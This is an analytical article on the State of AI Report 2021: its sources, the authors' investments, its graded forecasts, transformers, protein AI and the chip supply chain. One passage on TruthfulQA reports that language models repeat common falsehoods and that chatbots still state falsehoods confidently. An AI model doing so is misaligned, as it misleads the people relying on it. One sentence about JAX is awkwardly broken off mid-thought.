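# State of AI Report 2021: its findings, forecasts and reception

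## How the report was compiled, graded and received

The investors Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started the State of AI Report, an annual survey of artificial intelligence (AI) in the form of a slide deck, in 2018. The fourth edition came out on 12 October 2021 and has 188 slides. Benaich is the general partner of Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI and life science companies, and has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Hogarth co-founded the concert service Songkick and had invested in more than 100 start-ups by October 2021.

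Hogarth and Benaich (2021) describe *State of AI Report* as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen", and they give no rule for what they included. They sort the material into five parts: research (technical results), talent (who works in the field and where), industry (commercial uses and investment), politics (regulation, military AI and safety) and predictions (a single slide of forecasts). Research and industry together fill about two thirds of the report.

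Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning at ENS Paris, worked as research assistant. Benaich and Hogarth thank fourteen outside reviewers on one slide, including the researchers Andrej Karpathy and Sebastian Ruder. They don't say which slides each reviewer read, so the names are weak evidence that anyone checked a particular number.

Two early slides define eleven terms, though not "transformer", the design at the centre of the research part. A reader needs these:

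- Machine learning is software that gets better at a task by learning from data, without explicit instructions for it.
- A model is what comes out of that training, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers it learns. Their count is the usual measure of a model's size.
- Deep learning uses neural networks, which are many layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by the brain.
- A transformer is a neural network design that weighs every element of an input against the others to decide what matters.
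- Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a software agent by trial and error, with rewards and penalties.
- Natural language processing deals with human language, and computer vision with images and video.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

### What the slides rest on

The slides that summarise published papers are the most dependable, because readers can check them against the papers. One covers a review of AI for breast cancer screening, written for the UK National Screening Committee. Three of its studies compared 36 AI systems with radiologists. All 36 were less accurate than the consensus of two or more radiologists, and 94% were less accurate than the single radiologist who first read the scan. Hogarth and Benaich also pass on the reviewers' complaint that the studies were of poor quality and that none measured accuracy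 in screening practice. They can be properly sceptical of good news too. They report that a Greek system for choosing which travellers to test for Covid found 1.5 to 4 times as many infections as random selection, but add that random selection is a weak baseline.

The report's investment totals are a rough indication of a boom, but not much use for anything more precise. Slide 141 lists 182 AI "unicorns", start-ups worth at least $1 billion, with a combined value of $1.3 trillion. The country table underneath also adds up to 182 companies and 1.3 trillion, but in euros. A euro was worth about $1.16 at the time, so one of the currency signs must be wrong. It is probably the euro signs, because three slides later the report values all private AI companies together at €1.2 trillion, and the unicorns shouldn't be worth more than that unless some had already gone public. The text doesn't name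 a supplier for the data. A bigger worry is how loosely the report defines an AI company. One investment slide counts software companies "actively using AI" alongside companies built around it, which could include a good part of the software industry.

Slide 86 is based on a Twitter poll in which a Google researcher asked roughly how much academic and industry labs spend on computing each year. From the replies, Hogarth and Benaich infer that grant bodies often refuse to pay for computing and that most research groups have very few graphics chips to train models on. People who chose to answer a tweet are not a representative sample of research groups, and the slide's text doesn't give the number of replies. Yet in the executive summary, Hogarth and Benaich state without qualification that academic groups "struggle to compete on compute resources". That may well be true. Another slide reports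 a statistical analysis linking the gap between elite and other universities to access to computing power, which is much better evidence than the poll.

The report's material on named companies sometimes reads like their own marketing. Intenseye sells computer vision that watches workplaces for safety violations. According to the slide, it detected 1.8 million unsafe acts in 18 months and saved one customer 1,460 hours a year. The slide doesn't mention false alarms, and 1,460 hours is exactly four hours a day for 365 days, which looks like a multiplied estimate rather than a measurement. Figures like these show that a product exists and has customers, but not how well it works.

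The State of AI Report 2021 includes a headcount of people working on AI alignment, which it labels as primary research by its team. The report defines what was counted but doesn't explain how the people were found, so nobody else can repeat the count.

### The authors' investments

The conflict-of-interest statement is on slide 186, one slide after the closing thanks. Benaich and Hogarth declare there that they invest in or advise a number of the companies whose work they cite, either personally or through funds. The statement lists four of Hogarth's holdings: Anthropic, ClipDrop, Faculty AI and LabGenius.

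Three of these have slides of their own. The slide on LabGenius, which designs protein drugs, describes its molecules as about 400 times as potent as conventionally designed ones. ClipDrop, a photo app for people who sell things online, had a little over 11,000 subscribers, and its slide describes the technology as "powering a huge surge" in a second-hand market worth $27 billion. Anthropic, an AI lab that former OpenAI staff had recently founded, has two slides and a forecast. The text of these slides doesn't mention that one of the authors owned part of each company, so someone who read only the ClipDrop slide, for example, would have had no reason to discount its claim.

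The text of the statement lists nothing by name for Benaich. This is the larger gap, because his firm, Air Street Capital, invests in AI and life science start-ups, and the industry section of the deck has many slides on individual start-ups in those fields. Readers can't tell from the wording alone which of them, if any, were in his fund.

### Forecasts and grades

Each edition makes forecasts for the following 12 months, and the authors grade them in the next edition with a "yes", a "no" or occasionally a "sort of", and a line of evidence. In the 2021 edition, they gave their eight forecasts from 2020 five yeses, one "sort of" and two noes. Some of the yeses were lenient. They had predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters, and graded this a yes because Microsoft had shown that it could train models of up to 32 trillion, though they conceded that it was unclear whether such models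 learn anything better than existing ones do.

The full record is public. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives the wording, grade and reason for every forecast since 2018, including the eight from 2021, which the authors graded in October 2022:

| Forecast in the 2021 report | Grade | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers replace recurrent networks (an older design) in learning world models, simulations with which RL agents beat humans at large, rich games | Yes | Progress by two systems, Gato and IRIS |
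| ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, reaches a market value of $500 billion | No | About $165 billion |
| Anthropic publishes work on the level of GPT, Dota and AlphaGo, becoming a "third pole" of AGI research | No | Not yet |
| A large technology or chip company buys Graphcore, Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq or Mythic | No | No deal announced |
| Small hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks match the record on ImageNet, an image-labelling test, with a tenth of the parameters | Yes | Google's MaxViT "almost matched" it |
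| DeepMind releases a major breakthrough in the physical sciences | Yes | Three papers in mathematics and materials science |
| The JAX framework grows from 1% to 5% of new code repositories | No | Still under 1% |
| A new, well-funded AGI company forms with a plan for one sector | Yes | Adept |

The forecasts graded "no" are hard to dispute. Those graded "yes" took some judgement, and the later record makes them look more certain than they did at the time. A Russian lecture file, *LEKTsIYa 8 State of the art AI* (2022), reproduces part of the 2022 scorecard, including the caveat that Gato "is not trained with RL", which is missing from the 2026 version.

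The forecast about JAX deserved its grade of "no". JAX is a Google software package for machine learning research that combines automatic differentiation (the calculus behind training) with a compiler that makes code run fast. Its main rival was PyTorch, which 60% of the papers with public code used. Hogarth and Benaich were optimistic about JAX because it resembles numpy, a package scientists already knew, and a family of add-on libraries was growing around it. Of 14,500 models on the sharing site Hugging Face, 4,900 had a JAX version, compared with 11,500 for PyTorch and 1,200 for Google's older TensorFlow. They forecast that JAX's share of new repositories each month, as counted by the website Papers with Code, would rise from 1% to 5%. A year later it was still below 1%.

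The two numbers measure different things, and I suspect—or rather, the figures suggest—

 that the authors took one for the other. A JAX version on Hugging Face shows that somebody has ported a model. A new repository shows what a researcher chose for fresh work, and habits there change slowly. Still, the forecast had a number and an outside source for the count, which is more than most of the others had.

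Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a new AGI research company would form with significant backing and a roadmap for a "sector vertical", such as developer tools or life science. They graded this forecast a yes because of Adept, which some of the inventors of the transformer founded to pursue AGI by teaching AI to use software tools. Adept was new and its aim was AGI, so most of the forecast came true, but the sector part is a stretch because people use software in every sector. Amazon hired Adept's co-founders and some of its staff in June 2024 and licensed its technology, but this doesn't affect the grade, which was only about whether such a company would form.

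Across all editions, the State of AI Report scorecard has 69 graded forecasts: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Four of the eight forecasts in the 2021 set were hits, which is about average, and it is the only set with no partial hits.

The 48% success rate can't be judged on its own, because the State of AI Report never attaches probabilities to its forecasts, and being right half the time is impressive for unlikely events but poor for likely ones. The grading is also uneven. A 2023 forecast that an AI song would reach the top 10 of the Billboard Hot 100 or Spotify's top hits of 2024 counts as correct partly because of a song that reached number 27 in Germany. Another forecast, that a large AI company would acquire a maker of inference chips, was graded as correct after "acquires" had become "acquires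 or builds". To its credit, the report notes the change of wording on the scorecard and leaves all the misses up.

### Reception

Fortune covered the report on the day it came out. For *What's big in A.I. this year*, Kahn (2021) asked Benaich and Hogarth for the most important developments and reported five: companies trusting AI with critical operations, the rise of Chinese research, advances in biology, the spread of transformers, and the rush to build large language models. The list omits the alignment headcount, although Benaich and Hogarth had stressed in their launch note that safety research was lagging behind deployment. Kahn also repeated three of the eight forecasts, on chip start-ups, ASML and Anthropic, all of which were later graded "No".

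One of Kahn's five highlights was broader than the slide it came from. The slide is about a single institution, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which had no AI publications in 1980 and 30 years later led the world's institutions in publishing high-quality AI research. The executive summary changed this to "China universities", and Hogarth spoke to Kahn about China as a whole. VentureBeat then called China the world leader in academic AI research. A ranking of institutions can't establish that, since a country can have the most productive institution and still publish less in total than another country.

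VentureBeat otherwise gave a fuller account than Fortune. It led with transformers and the unicorn figures, and it was good on the bad news, including the failure of AI to diagnose Covid from chest scans and the breast cancer review. It mentioned AI safety, but not how few people worked on it. It also reported that a transformer had halved the error in the National Grid's forecasts of electricity demand. That holds for forecasts one hour ahead, where the error fell by 58%; a day ahead it fell by 14%. (The article gives the length of the deck as 168 slides, 20 short.)

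ZDNet's interest was more practical. George Anadiotis interviewed the authors for a podcast, *The State of AI Report, 2021* (Anadiotis, 2021). The accompanying article, *The state of AI in 2021* (2021), is mostly about bad data and keeping machine learning systems working once they are in use. It says the authors' forecasts "are doing pretty well", citing two successes. In the article, Benaich explained that investing in young companies gives them both access to major labs, academic groups, start-ups and people in government. This access is an advantage over outside analysts, but it comes from the same investments that create their conflicts of interest. A second ZDNet piece, *Artificial intelligence sees more funding, but needs more people and better data*, did quote the authors' worry about "under-resourced AI-alignment efforts".

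Safety got more prominence on Azeem Azhar's podcast in November. The description of the episode, Exponential View's *The AI Revolution is Just Beginning (with Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth)* (2021), lists keeping the technology safe for humanity as a topic, alongside medicine, defence and the flood of investment.

This coverage contained little substantive criticism. Practitioners seem to have used the deck mainly as a digest. Daniel (2021), for example, devoted a whole issue, *Machine Learning Monthly Newsletter October 2021*, to summarising favourite parts. Kahn made the sharpest judgement, calling the authors "half-right" for predicting that Nvidia's purchase of the chip designer Arm would fail, when regulators were still looking into it. Neither Fortune nor VentureBeat mentioned the conflicts of interest, even though Fortune repeated the forecast about Anthropic and introduced Hogarth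 as a prominent angel investor.

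## Transformers beyond language and AI in biology

The main technical finding of the 2021 report was that the transformer had spread beyond language. In the executive summary, Hogarth and Benaich describe it as "emerging as a general purpose architecture for machine learning". They had forecast in their 2020 edition that attention-based networks would take the lead in computer vision, and Google researchers posted the decisive paper that same month. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* still ranks that forecast as probably their best, judged by its consequences.

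### Self-attention, and images as sequences

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for translation. Recurrent networks, the usual design until then, worked through a sentence one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once and combines them through self-attention. Each layer multiplies every item in the sequence by three learned matrices, which gives the item a query, a key and a value (each a list of numbers). Multiplying one item's query by another item's key gives a score for how much the second matters to the first. For the whole sequence, the calculation is:

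$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function turns each item's scores into positive weights that add to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then replaces each item with the weighted average of all the values. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ prevents long keys from producing large scores, which would put nearly all the weight on one item, and the network would barely learn.

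A standard transformer scores every item in its input against every other item, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the input's length. This is manageable for a sentence, but an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, and comparing all pairs once would take about 2.5 billion scores.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, avoided this problem by cutting the image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which reduces the number of scores to 38,416. Their Vision Transformer (ViT) flattens each patch into a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a learned matrix, adds a learned code for the patch's position, and passes the sequence to a standard transformer as if the patches were words.

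Convolutional networks, the older design for vision, slide small filters across the picture, so they start out treating neighbouring pixels as related and a cat as a cat wherever it appears. ViT has to learn nearly all of this from data. After training only on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, it was a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of similar size. After pre-training on 303 million images from a private Google collection, its first guess at the label was right for 88.55% of ImageNet images (top-1 accuracy), narrowly beating the previous best.

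The 90.45% ImageNet accuracy that Hogarth and Benaich credit to ViT comes from a later model with two billion parameters, which Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scaling Vision Transformers*. By October 2021, CoAtNet, a hybrid of attention and convolution, had surpassed it with 90.88%. Hogarth and Benaich note this on the ViT slide, but their scorecard two slides earlier still reads "Vision Transformers are #1 on ImageNet". Their "yes" for the 2020 forecast is still correct because CoAtNet also uses attention.

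### Perceiver and the squared cost

Cutting data into patches works for images but not for data without a grid. *Perceiver* (Jaegle, Gimeno and colleagues, 2021) describes a DeepMind model that takes raw pixels. The pixels supply the keys and values, and 512 learned vectors supply the queries, so one pass over an image of 50,176 pixels takes 50,176 × 512 attention scores, or about 25.7 million. The later layers apply self-attention only among the 512 vectors, which takes 262,144 scores per layer. With M inputs, N learned vectors and L layers, the number of scores grows as MN + LN², so adding a layer adds the same number of scores whatever the image size. Compressing 50,176 pixels into 512 vectors can lose detail, but the model can read the pixels several times to capture more of it.

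The 2021 report says that Perceiver "solves" the problem that attention's computation grows with the square of the input length. This is mathematically correct, but language model developers didn't adopt this kind of solution. A year later, Hogarth and Benaich listed GPT-3, PaLM and seven other large language models and noted that all nine used the original attention layer. The proposed savings mattered only for long inputs, and the new methods made models less universal and often didn't reduce computing time as promised.

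### How general is the transformer?

Perceiver's results on scrambled images are good evidence for generality. Each pixel was tagged with its position before the pixel order was scrambled. Perceiver scored 78.0% with or without scrambling, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, dropped from 73.5% to 39.4%, and a small ViT from 76.7% to 61.7%. But 78.0% is a long way below 90%, and Perceiver scored only 70.9% when it had to learn the position tags, so even this very general design needed some information about the layout of an image.

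Hogarth and Benaich also give examples from speech recognition and 3D vision. Very large Conformer models had the lowest error rates yet on LibriSpeech, a standard speech recognition test. Conformers also contain convolutions, so the result can't be credited to attention alone. On 3D point clouds, the sets of points that laser scanners produce, Point Transformers divided scanned scenes into labelled parts with an average overlap of 70.4% between predicted and true regions, 3.3 percentage points above the previous best.

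The most suggestive example uses GPT-2, a text model from OpenAI. Researchers from UC Berkeley, Facebook and Google retrained under 0.1% of its parameters, in the input and output layers and some small rescaling steps, and left the rest as they were after training only on text. The model got strong results on a different kind of task.

The report also includes counterevidence, on a slide about the comeback of older designs. Google researchers found that pre-training helped convolutional networks for language as much as it helped transformers, and their convolutional model beat T5, a leading transformer, on seven of eight tasks. Transformers still did better where distant parts of a text depend on each other. In vision, *MLP-Mixer* (Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) got competitive results without attention or convolution, using simple layers that alternately mix information within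 image patches and across them. So some of the transformer's apparent success was probably due to pre-training on a great deal of data.

In *CoAtNet*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021) separated the two effects better than anything on the slides. They trained five designs of similar size, from all convolution to nearly all attention. When trained on ImageNet alone, the designs with more convolution generalized better to new images. When trained on more than 300 million images, the best designs had convolution in the early stages and attention in the later ones. The ViT-style design ranked in the middle and pure convolution came last. I would call the transformer general-purpose in the sense that it works almost anywhere with enough data, not that it is always the best choice.

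Later results fit this reading. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) describes a ViT more than five times the size of the previous largest model of its kind, and performance kept improving with size. With little data, transformers and convolutional networks still score about the same. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy for a transformer trained on ImageNet alone, against 85.5% for the convolutional networks in its comparison. The convolutional network NFNet-F5 had already scored 86.0% in 2021, though on larger images.

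### What language models could not do in 2021

The 2021 report acknowledged the weaknesses of language models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored between 3% and 7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, while a computer science doctoral student with no great interest in mathematics scored 40%. Hogarth and Benaich warned in the slide's title not to expect help from language models on maths tests.

That warning was out of date within a year. Benaich and Hogarth (2022) reported in *State of AI Report 2022* that Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on scientific text, had scored 50.3%. Forecasters had expected the year's best score to be 13%. Minerva wrote out its intermediate steps, and its developers took the most common answer from several attempts. Benaich and Hogarth also note that the test checks only the final answer, so a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was valid.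 In January 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 97% on a 500-problem selection from MATH. By 2026 the leading models were working on unsolved research problems, and competition questions like these no longer distinguish between them.

AI models also improved at programming. In 2021, every model tested on a set of 10,000 coding questions scored well below 5% on the intermediate and hard problems. The next year, DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked in the top half of entrants on Codeforces, a programming competition site.

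TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods about health, law, conspiracies and similar subjects. The best model in 2021 answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models generally did worse. The result is less damning for large models than it looks, because the questions were chosen to fool the largest GPT-3, and the same models were fairly truthful on ordinary trivia. Today's chatbots still state falsehoods confidently, but TruthfulQA is a poor way to measure how often, because its questions have been online since 2021 and a high score in 2026 could partly reflect memorised answers.

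### AlphaFold 2 and designed proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP, a contest to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet released. Its median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, and the next-best group's was almost three times as large. It works roughly like this:

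1. The system searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two positions tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein.
2. It builds one table from the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain.
3. Attention layers pass information back and forth between the tables. To update the entry for amino acids A and B, the network also uses the entries for A and C and for C and B, because the three distances have to form a possible triangle.
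4. A final module treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and moves and rotates the pieces into a 3D structure.
5. The system feeds its result back in and repeats the process, then gives a confidence score for each part of the structure.

The 2021 report's slide is mostly right about this, but it misleadingly describes a graph whose edges connect amino acids that are close together as if the system had this graph to begin with. In the method DeepMind published, the system has to find the graph. The second table covers every pair of amino acids because nobody knows in advance which ones will end up close.

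The slide was also too optimistic about timing. It repeated a plan to increase the number of available structures more than 700-fold by the end of 2021, from the roughly 190,000 that laboratories had measured to over 130 million. The database had only about a million structures, all predicted rather than measured, until 2022. DeepMind then expanded it to 200 million predictions, exceeding the target after the deadline.

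David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold within about half a year of the contest, without detailed access to DeepMind's method. The system passes information between the sequence, a map of distances and the 3D coordinates, and comes close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy. It can also predict how several proteins fit together. Hogarth and Benaich quote the laboratory's remark that DeepMind needed several graphics chips running for days to make each prediction. This was out of date by October 2021, because the version DeepMind released in July handled a medium-sized protein in minutes on one chip. The slide's larger point, that the ideas spread very quickly, is sound.

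I am less convinced by the executive summary's claim that proteins and RNA are "being simulated with high fidelity". AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape but does not simulate its movement. ARES, the RNA system, only scores candidate shapes that another program produces. Its developers trained it on 18 RNA molecules, and in the challenge the slide describes, it picked the best candidate for each of four molecules. This was impressive for so little training data, but results on four molecules are weak evidence of "high fidelity".

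Another team used a language model to design new proteins. They trained it to predict the next amino acid in more than 280 million protein sequences, then used it to generate lysozymes, enzymes that kill bacteria, from five families. The artificial enzymes performed about as well as natural ones, even when their sequences were only 44% similar. X-ray measurements of one showed the expected fold, with the active parts in the right positions. The evidence is strong because the team made and tested the proteins. Hogarth and Benaich introduce the work by asking whether AI could create functions beyond those produced by evolution, but the experiment didn't test this, since natural lysozymes already do the same job.

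### Drug companies and breast screening

The report's commercial claims rested on much weaker evidence. Recursion, which uses automated microscopy to look for drugs, raised $436 million when it listed on Nasdaq in April 2021, and had four drugs in human trials. Exscientia listed in October, valued at more than $3 billion. It had put what Hogarth and Benaich call the first three AI-designed drugs into phase 1, the earliest stage of human testing. The company said it took 12 months to get from a biological target to a promising compound, compared with an industry average of 54. The executive summary presents the two listings as "further validating their potential".

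They validated investors' interest. But Phase 1 mainly tests safety, and most drugs that fail do so later because they don't work well enough. Faster early development doesn't help much with that. The nearest thing to evidence from patients was a trial of Allcyte's system, which tests existing drugs on a patient's own cancer cells. The trial included 56 people with blood cancer. Those who received AI-guided treatment had a 55% response rate, and their disease took longer to get worse than it had on their previous treatment. That comparison is weaker evidence than a comparison with a randomly chosen control group.

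Hogarth and Benaich were more cautious about breast screening than in their drug slides, which would have benefited from the same caution. In the breast screening review, 94% of the AI systems did worse than the original radiologist, and the reviewers concluded that AI raised too many false alarms to replace the usual reading by two radiologists. A randomised trial with about 80,000 women in Sweden later tested AI in actual screening. Its first results, in 2023, showed that radiologists using AI found at least as many cancers with 44% less reading work. This result is compatible with the review because the AI helped to decide which scans needed a second reader and did not replace the radiologists.

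The drug companies had a harder time. Recursion bought Exscientia in November 2024 in an all-share deal. The deal was worth about $688 million when announced, less than a quarter of Exscientia's value when it went public. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, one of its early clinical drugs, after longer follow-up did not confirm signs of benefit.

AI-designed drugs as a group have done better than that suggests. By October 2022 the leading AI drug companies had 18 candidates in clinical testing, though, as Benaich and Hogarth warn, this did not mean 18 successful treatments. The most encouraging result came in 2025 from Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 on placebo. A result from so few patients can justify a larger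 trial, which would be needed to establish whether the drug works.

### Three forecasts graded "yes"

The 2021 report predicted that small hybrids would match CoAtNet-7's accuracy on ImageNet with a tenth of its parameters, a forecast specific enough to check numerically. The forecasters marked it "yes", citing Google's MaxViT. The figures below come from Dai and colleagues and from *MaxViT*, by Tu, Talebi and colleagues.

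| Model | Published | Parameters | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAtNet-7 (the record) | June 2021 | 2.44 billion | 90.88% |
| CoAtNet-5 | June 2021 | 688 million | 89.77% |
| CoAtNet-4 | June 2021 | 275 million | 89.11% |
| MaxViT-XL (the evidence for "yes") | 2022 | 475 million | 89.53% |
| MaxViT-L | 2022 | 212 million | 89.41% |
| What the forecast required | by October 2022 | 244 million | 90.88% |

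MaxViT-XL has about 5 times fewer parameters than CoAtNet-7, not 10, and makes about 15% more errors. MaxViT-L would have been a better example, since it is small enough and only slightly less accurate than MaxViT-XL, but it would still have missed on accuracy. CoAtNet-5 had scored higher than either MaxViT model four months before the forecast. The grade should have been "no" or, generously, "sort of".

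The forecast about world models was that transformers would replace recurrent networks in building them, and that RL agents would use them to beat humans in "large and rich" games. DeepMind's Gato, a single transformer, performed hundreds of tasks, but it learned from examples rather than by RL. In the 2022 edition, Hogarth and Benaich wrote on one slide that Gato "partially proves" the forecast, but they marked it "yes" on the scorecard. IRIS, from the University of Geneva, fit the forecast much better. Its agent learned inside a transformer's simulation and beat humans on 10 of 26 Atari games after very little play.

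But old Atari games are not large and rich environments, so the forecast can't have been about them. The 2021 report had a slide on DreamerV2, an agent that had already surpassed human-level performance on a set of 55 Atari tasks using a world model. If Atari counted, the only new part of the forecast was the switch to transformers. IRIS showed that the switch was possible, so the forecast deserves a "sort of".

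Three papers support the "yes" given to the forecast of a major DeepMind breakthrough in the physical sciences, but two of them are mathematics. In one, a neural network helped mathematicians find a new theorem about knots and propose an algorithm for a 40-year-old conjecture. In the other, AlphaTensor found new matrix multiplication methods by treating the problem as a single-player game. The third paper, in physical science, used a neural network to approximate a formula central to density functional theory, which chemists and materials scientists use to calculate the energy of electrons.

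The next slide had a better example. DeepMind had trained an RL system to control the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor in Lausanne, which need adjusting thousands of times a second to keep extremely hot plasma off the walls. The system learned in simulation, then worked on the real machine, and it could hold the plasma in new shapes. That is plainly physics, and together with the electron paper it justifies the "yes", if one accepts that "major" is a matter of opinion.

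## Chip supply and national self-sufficiency

Large transformers train on thousands of specialised chips, and in 2021 no country could make the most advanced of these alone. Slides 112 to 118 of the 2021 report cover this dependence. Hogarth and Benaich argue that over 30 years, chipmaking split among regions that each specialised in part of the work. Making chips takes more than 50 types of processing and testing equipment and about 300 materials, and at more than 50 points in the chain a single region provides at least 65% of the world's supply.

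The pandemic showed how fragile the chip supply was. Buyers waited more than four months for chips, and carmakers stood to lose $110 billion in sales. The US and Europe responded by earmarking $200 billion to make more chips at home. Hogarth and Benaich doubt that this would be enough for self-sufficiency, which they estimate would cost more than $1 trillion up front, or six times what the whole industry spent on research and equipment in 2019.

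### Where the figures come from

The text of the slides gives no source for these numbers. The 50 weak points, the 65% threshold and the trillion dollars all match an April 2021 study by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies and was lobbying for subsidies at the time. The study's scenario had every major region building a complete supply chain, large enough to cover its own consumption at 2019 levels. The trillion dollars is the combined cost for all regions, including China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, so comparing it with American and European money alone overstates the gap. No government was planning anything so complete, and the study recommended subsidies for much less domestic capacity.

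The slide's figure of $200 billion earmarked looks too high. In October 2021 the American share, $52 billion, had passed the Senate but not the House of Representatives. Four months later, the European Commission proposed the European Chips Act, which aimed for €43 billion (about $49 billion) of public and private money. The two sums add up to roughly half the slide's figure.

The car figure was too low. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in May 2021 that carmakers would lose $110 billion in revenue that year because they would build 3.9 million fewer vehicles. In September, about three weeks before the 2021 report came out, it raised those estimates to $210 billion and 7.7 million vehicles. Both revenue figures are for lost production, and carmakers recovered some of that money by charging more for the cars they built.

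A shortage of car chips is weak evidence about the supply of chips for AI. Cars mostly use cheap chips from older production lines, and Hogarth and Benaich note that large technology companies had not been complaining about supply. The main supply risk for AI was in the machines that print the most advanced chips.

### ASML and the $500 billion forecast

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The best older machines use ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb light at that wavelength, so the process takes place in a vacuum, with mirrors instead of lenses. The light comes from droplets of molten tin, which a laser turns into glowing plasma about 50,000 times a second.

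Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. In 2021 each had more than 100,000 parts, cost about $150 million and was shipped in 40 freight containers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for NVIDIA, Apple and many others, needed them for its two most advanced production processes. A competitor would have to reproduce the machine and find suppliers for parts such as its extremely precise mirrors, which the German firm Zeiss makes. In June 2026, TVP World's *ASML becomes most valuable European company ever at 700 billion* still described ASML as the only company capable of producing EUV systems.

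ASML was worth $367 billion when Hogarth and Benaich forecast that it would reach $500 billion within a year. This required a rise of 36%, which must have seemed modest for a company whose value had tripled since just before the pandemic. But by 3 October 2022 it was worth about $165 billion, a fall of 55%. Its sales grew from €18.6 billion in 2021 to €21.2 billion in 2022, but rising interest rates cut what investors would pay for technology shares in general. Hogarth and Benaich had good evidence that ASML was indispensable, but this was a weak basis for predicting its share price 12 months later.

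ASML's market value passed $500 billion more than three years after the deadline. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported the milestone on 15 January 2026, the day TSMC announced that it would spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new plant and equipment that year. Analysts had expected $46 billion. ASML's value reached about €453 billion ($527 billion) that day, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The rise to $500 billion from October 2021 averages about 7.5% a year.

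ASML's market value kept climbing, reaching $674 billion in June (James, 2026, *ASML becomes Europe's most valuable company ever*) and about $700 billion in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch company ASML is $300bn from a trillion*). The headline of a German market report of 14 October, *ASML-Aktie +3%* (2026), gives a valuation of 600 billion without a currency. The figure must be in euros, because the shares were up about 69% on the year by then, compared with 24% when the company was worth €453 billion. That implies a value of around €617 billion, or a little over $700 billion at January's exchange rate.

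This time ASML's business grew too, with sales of €32.7 billion in 2025 (ASML, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it sold a record €11.7 billion, more than in the first half of 2021, and warned that it couldn't keep up with demand from AI, as Euronews reported.

### NVIDIA's bid for Arm

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2020 to buy the British chip designer Arm from the Japanese group SoftBank for $40 billion. More than 95% of smartphones depend on Arm's designs. Arm licenses them to companies that compete with each other and with NVIDIA, so its customers feared it would stop being neutral. In Britain the deal also became a symbol of lost corporate influence. NVIDIA waited eight months to file its formal application with the Chinese competition authorities, which could have added up to 18 months of delay.

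Hogarth and Benaich forecast in 2020 that NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm. In October 2021 they counted this as correct, on the grounds that the deal had missed its deadline. By their own account, though, NVIDIA had allowed 18 months, until March 2022. The company had said that it would miss that date and needed until September 2022, but the deadline was still five months away. Kahn's verdict of "half-right" was more accurate, although he described the forecast more narrowly, as a prediction that regulators would block the deal.

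The European Commission opened an in-depth investigation into NVIDIA's purchase of Arm two weeks after the 2021 report came out, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block it in December. NVIDIA and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, citing regulatory obstacles, and SoftBank kept a $1.25 billion deposit. The forecast was therefore right, but the State of AI Report 2021 had counted it as correct four months before the deal collapsed. The slide mentions an idea then circulating in Britain that Arm should return to the stock market. Arm did so in September 2023, at a value of about $54 billion, but it listed in New York rather than London.

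### Five chip start-ups

The forecast of a wave of consolidation in AI chips required a large technology or chip company to buy at least one of five start-ups, all of which were designing alternatives to NVIDIA's chips. None found a buyer within the year, and their later histories differ widely:

| Company | Main events up to early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Graphcore | SoftBank bought it in July 2024, reportedly for about $600 million. Investors had valued it at about $2.8 billion in 2020. |
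| Groq | NVIDIA licensed its technology and hired its founder in December 2025, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq remained a separate company. |
| SambaNova | Intel negotiated to buy it in late 2025. The talks failed, and Intel joined a funding round in February 2026 instead. |
| Cerebras | It filed to go public in September 2024, then raised $1.1 billion privately and withdrew the filing a year later. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy more than $10 billion of computing from it. |
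| Mythic | It ran out of cash in November 2022. Investors rescued it with $13 million in March 2023 and put in another $125 million in December 2025. |

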